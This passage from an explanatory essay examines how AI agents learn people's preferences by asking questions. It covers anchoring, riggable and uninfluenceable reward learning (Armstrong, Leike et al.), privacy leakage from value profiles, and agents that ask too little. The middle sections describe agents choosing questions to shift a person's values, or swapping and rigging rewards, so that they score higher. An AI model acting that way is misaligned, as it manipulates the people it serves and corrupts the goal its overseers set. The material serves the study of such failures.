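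There is also no settled explanation for why asking people about a behaviour can change it. Questions might bring people's attitudes to mind, make them uncomfortable about not living up to their standards, or lead them to imagine the behaviour so that it comes more easily later. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these. The trials used questionnaires that were the same for everyone, so they can't show how much influence an agent would have if it talked to someone every day and chose its questions based on their effects.

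### Agents that gain by steering answers

An agent may have a reason to choose questions that change the person's values. Suppose an assistant tries to maximise the benefit of its bookings, measured by the values the person ends up with. It can book a taxi that costs 20 dollars more than the bus and saves an hour. If the person values an hour at 25 dollars, the taxi gains them 5 dollars. If the assistant first asks whether they would pay 64 dollars to save an hour, and anchoring works as in the example above, their valuation rises to 36.70 dollars and the taxi appears to gain them 16.70 dollars. The question more than triples the assistant's score without benefiting the person. An agent rewarded for becoming certain about someone's values could have a similar incentive, because a person who adopts whatever price they hear is easy to predict.

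*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that pursue a reward function while still learning it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. A child who wants to be a banker can earn a reward of 10, and one who wants to be a doctor can earn only 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get more reward by asking the mother, but learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen it.

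Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy π affects which reward function it will learn on average. It is unriggable if the following average is the same for every π:

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

The sum runs over every possible history h of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average reward function the agent would infer from that history. Ordinary Bayesian updating passes this test. In the first example with the 32-dollar trip, the two equally likely answers moved the estimate of v to about 44 or about 20 dollars, so the average stayed at 32. But this calculation assumes v is fixed. If the question changes v and the assistant's goal changes with v, the assistant can gain by picking a question that moves v in a favorable direction.

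In small grid worlds, riggable learning led to two opposite failures. When the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her, because only her answer could make banking its official goal. This wasted effort whichever career was right. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it counted each career as 50% likely to be right, so going for the banker's money looked better than learning that it should be a doctor. By the doctor's reward function, it earned −0.1 instead of a possible 0.9.

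Passing the test isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the average doesn't change, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, calling a process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter.

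They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the one that would have been in the envelope if we had never switched it on, writing a new message achieves nothing. In general, the designers pick a default policy π₀, and the agent's goal is what it would have learned by following that policy:

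P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

Here μ is the actual environment, including how people would respond. The agent can take any action, but its actions no longer affect which reward function counts as right. In the grid worlds, the default policy was to ask the mother. With that default, the agent went straight to the money when it knew she would say "banker", and to the doctor's stethoscope when it knew she would say "doctor".

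This solution is hard to apply to real people. Nobody can observe what a person would have said without the agent's influence, so the agent has to predict it, and the digital twins showed how poorly current models predict individuals. A more practical default might be for the agent to actually give people a short, neutral questionnaire before it starts work. The designers would still have to decide what counts as neutral, just as the experiment assumed the mother was right. Armstrong and colleagues also note that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to get a lot right in advance, which is a serious drawback if they expect to make mistakes.

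Some influence is also welcome. For example, GPT-4's interview questions raised points that people hadn't considered. An agent that acted only on what people would have said beforehand would ignore what they learned from the conversation.

### What a value profile gives away

An accurate estimate of someone's values is useful to other people too. Suppose a railway sells a faster ticket that saves an hour. If it knows only that a traveller values the hour at somewhere between 0 and 64 dollars, it earns the most by charging 32 dollars. A traveller who values the hour at 47 dollars buys the ticket and is 15 dollars better off. If the railway has seen the assistant's estimate, it can charge that traveller 46 dollars and leave them only 1 dollar better off.

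Efficient questions expose a person's values faster. Six leaked answers from a halving search can reveal as much as over a hundred answers to random questions, and the person may not realise how much they have disclosed.

A profile can also identify the person it describes. If each question split the population in half, about 33 answers would single out one person among eight billion. In practice it would take more, because people make mistakes and their preferences are correlated. But rare answers narrow the search much faster. If 2% of travellers need step-free access, a "yes" provides 5.6 bits of information, nearly as much as six answers to questions that split the population in half, and reveals something about the person's health. Correlations also let an agent infer things that nobody told it, such as a wish for refundable tickets from an answer about time.

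One protection is to learn only what the decision requires. To choose between the bus and the taxi, the assistant needs to know only whether v, the value of an hour, is more than 20 dollars. Regan and Boutilier's agent asked only questions that would reduce regret, and it found the best policy while most of its uncertainty about the rewards remained.

But an agent that stores less may ask more questions. The review that Zhang and colleagues tested worked best when the agent kept every reply word for word. It was less able to pick out the questions worth asking when the agent kept only a summary. Their agent kept its memory for a single conversation, whereas a personal assistant might keep its memory for years.

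### The harm of asking too little

Many agents still ask too few of the right questions. In the online shopping tasks, each simulated customer had about seven requirements that they would mention only if asked. Even with no limit on questions, the agents discovered 31% of them. Zhang and colleagues consider this a bigger problem in these tasks than unnecessary questions. The memory-guided review made this problem slightly worse, because it sometimes mistook the options on a product page for the customer's preferences and blocked the question. When the agent had to give a proper reason for each block, its reward rose by 5.2 points on the three models tested.

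People also have more to correct when an agent doesn't ask questions. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people requested a change to suit their preferences after 19% of recommendations when the assistant had asked no questions, and after 11% when it had asked some.

People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. The users who approved 97% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but they also show people what the agent is trying to do, and people see far fewer of them. This suggests that agents should ask about the overall plan and skip most small confirmations.

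Whether an agent can safely skip those confirmations depends on what happens when it is wrong. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give their agents more autonomy, most wanted agents that finish their work reliably. In more than half of the answers, developers also asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. A travel assistant could make its bookings reversible by choosing refundable tickets, but it would need to know whether the traveller thinks they are worth the extra cost.
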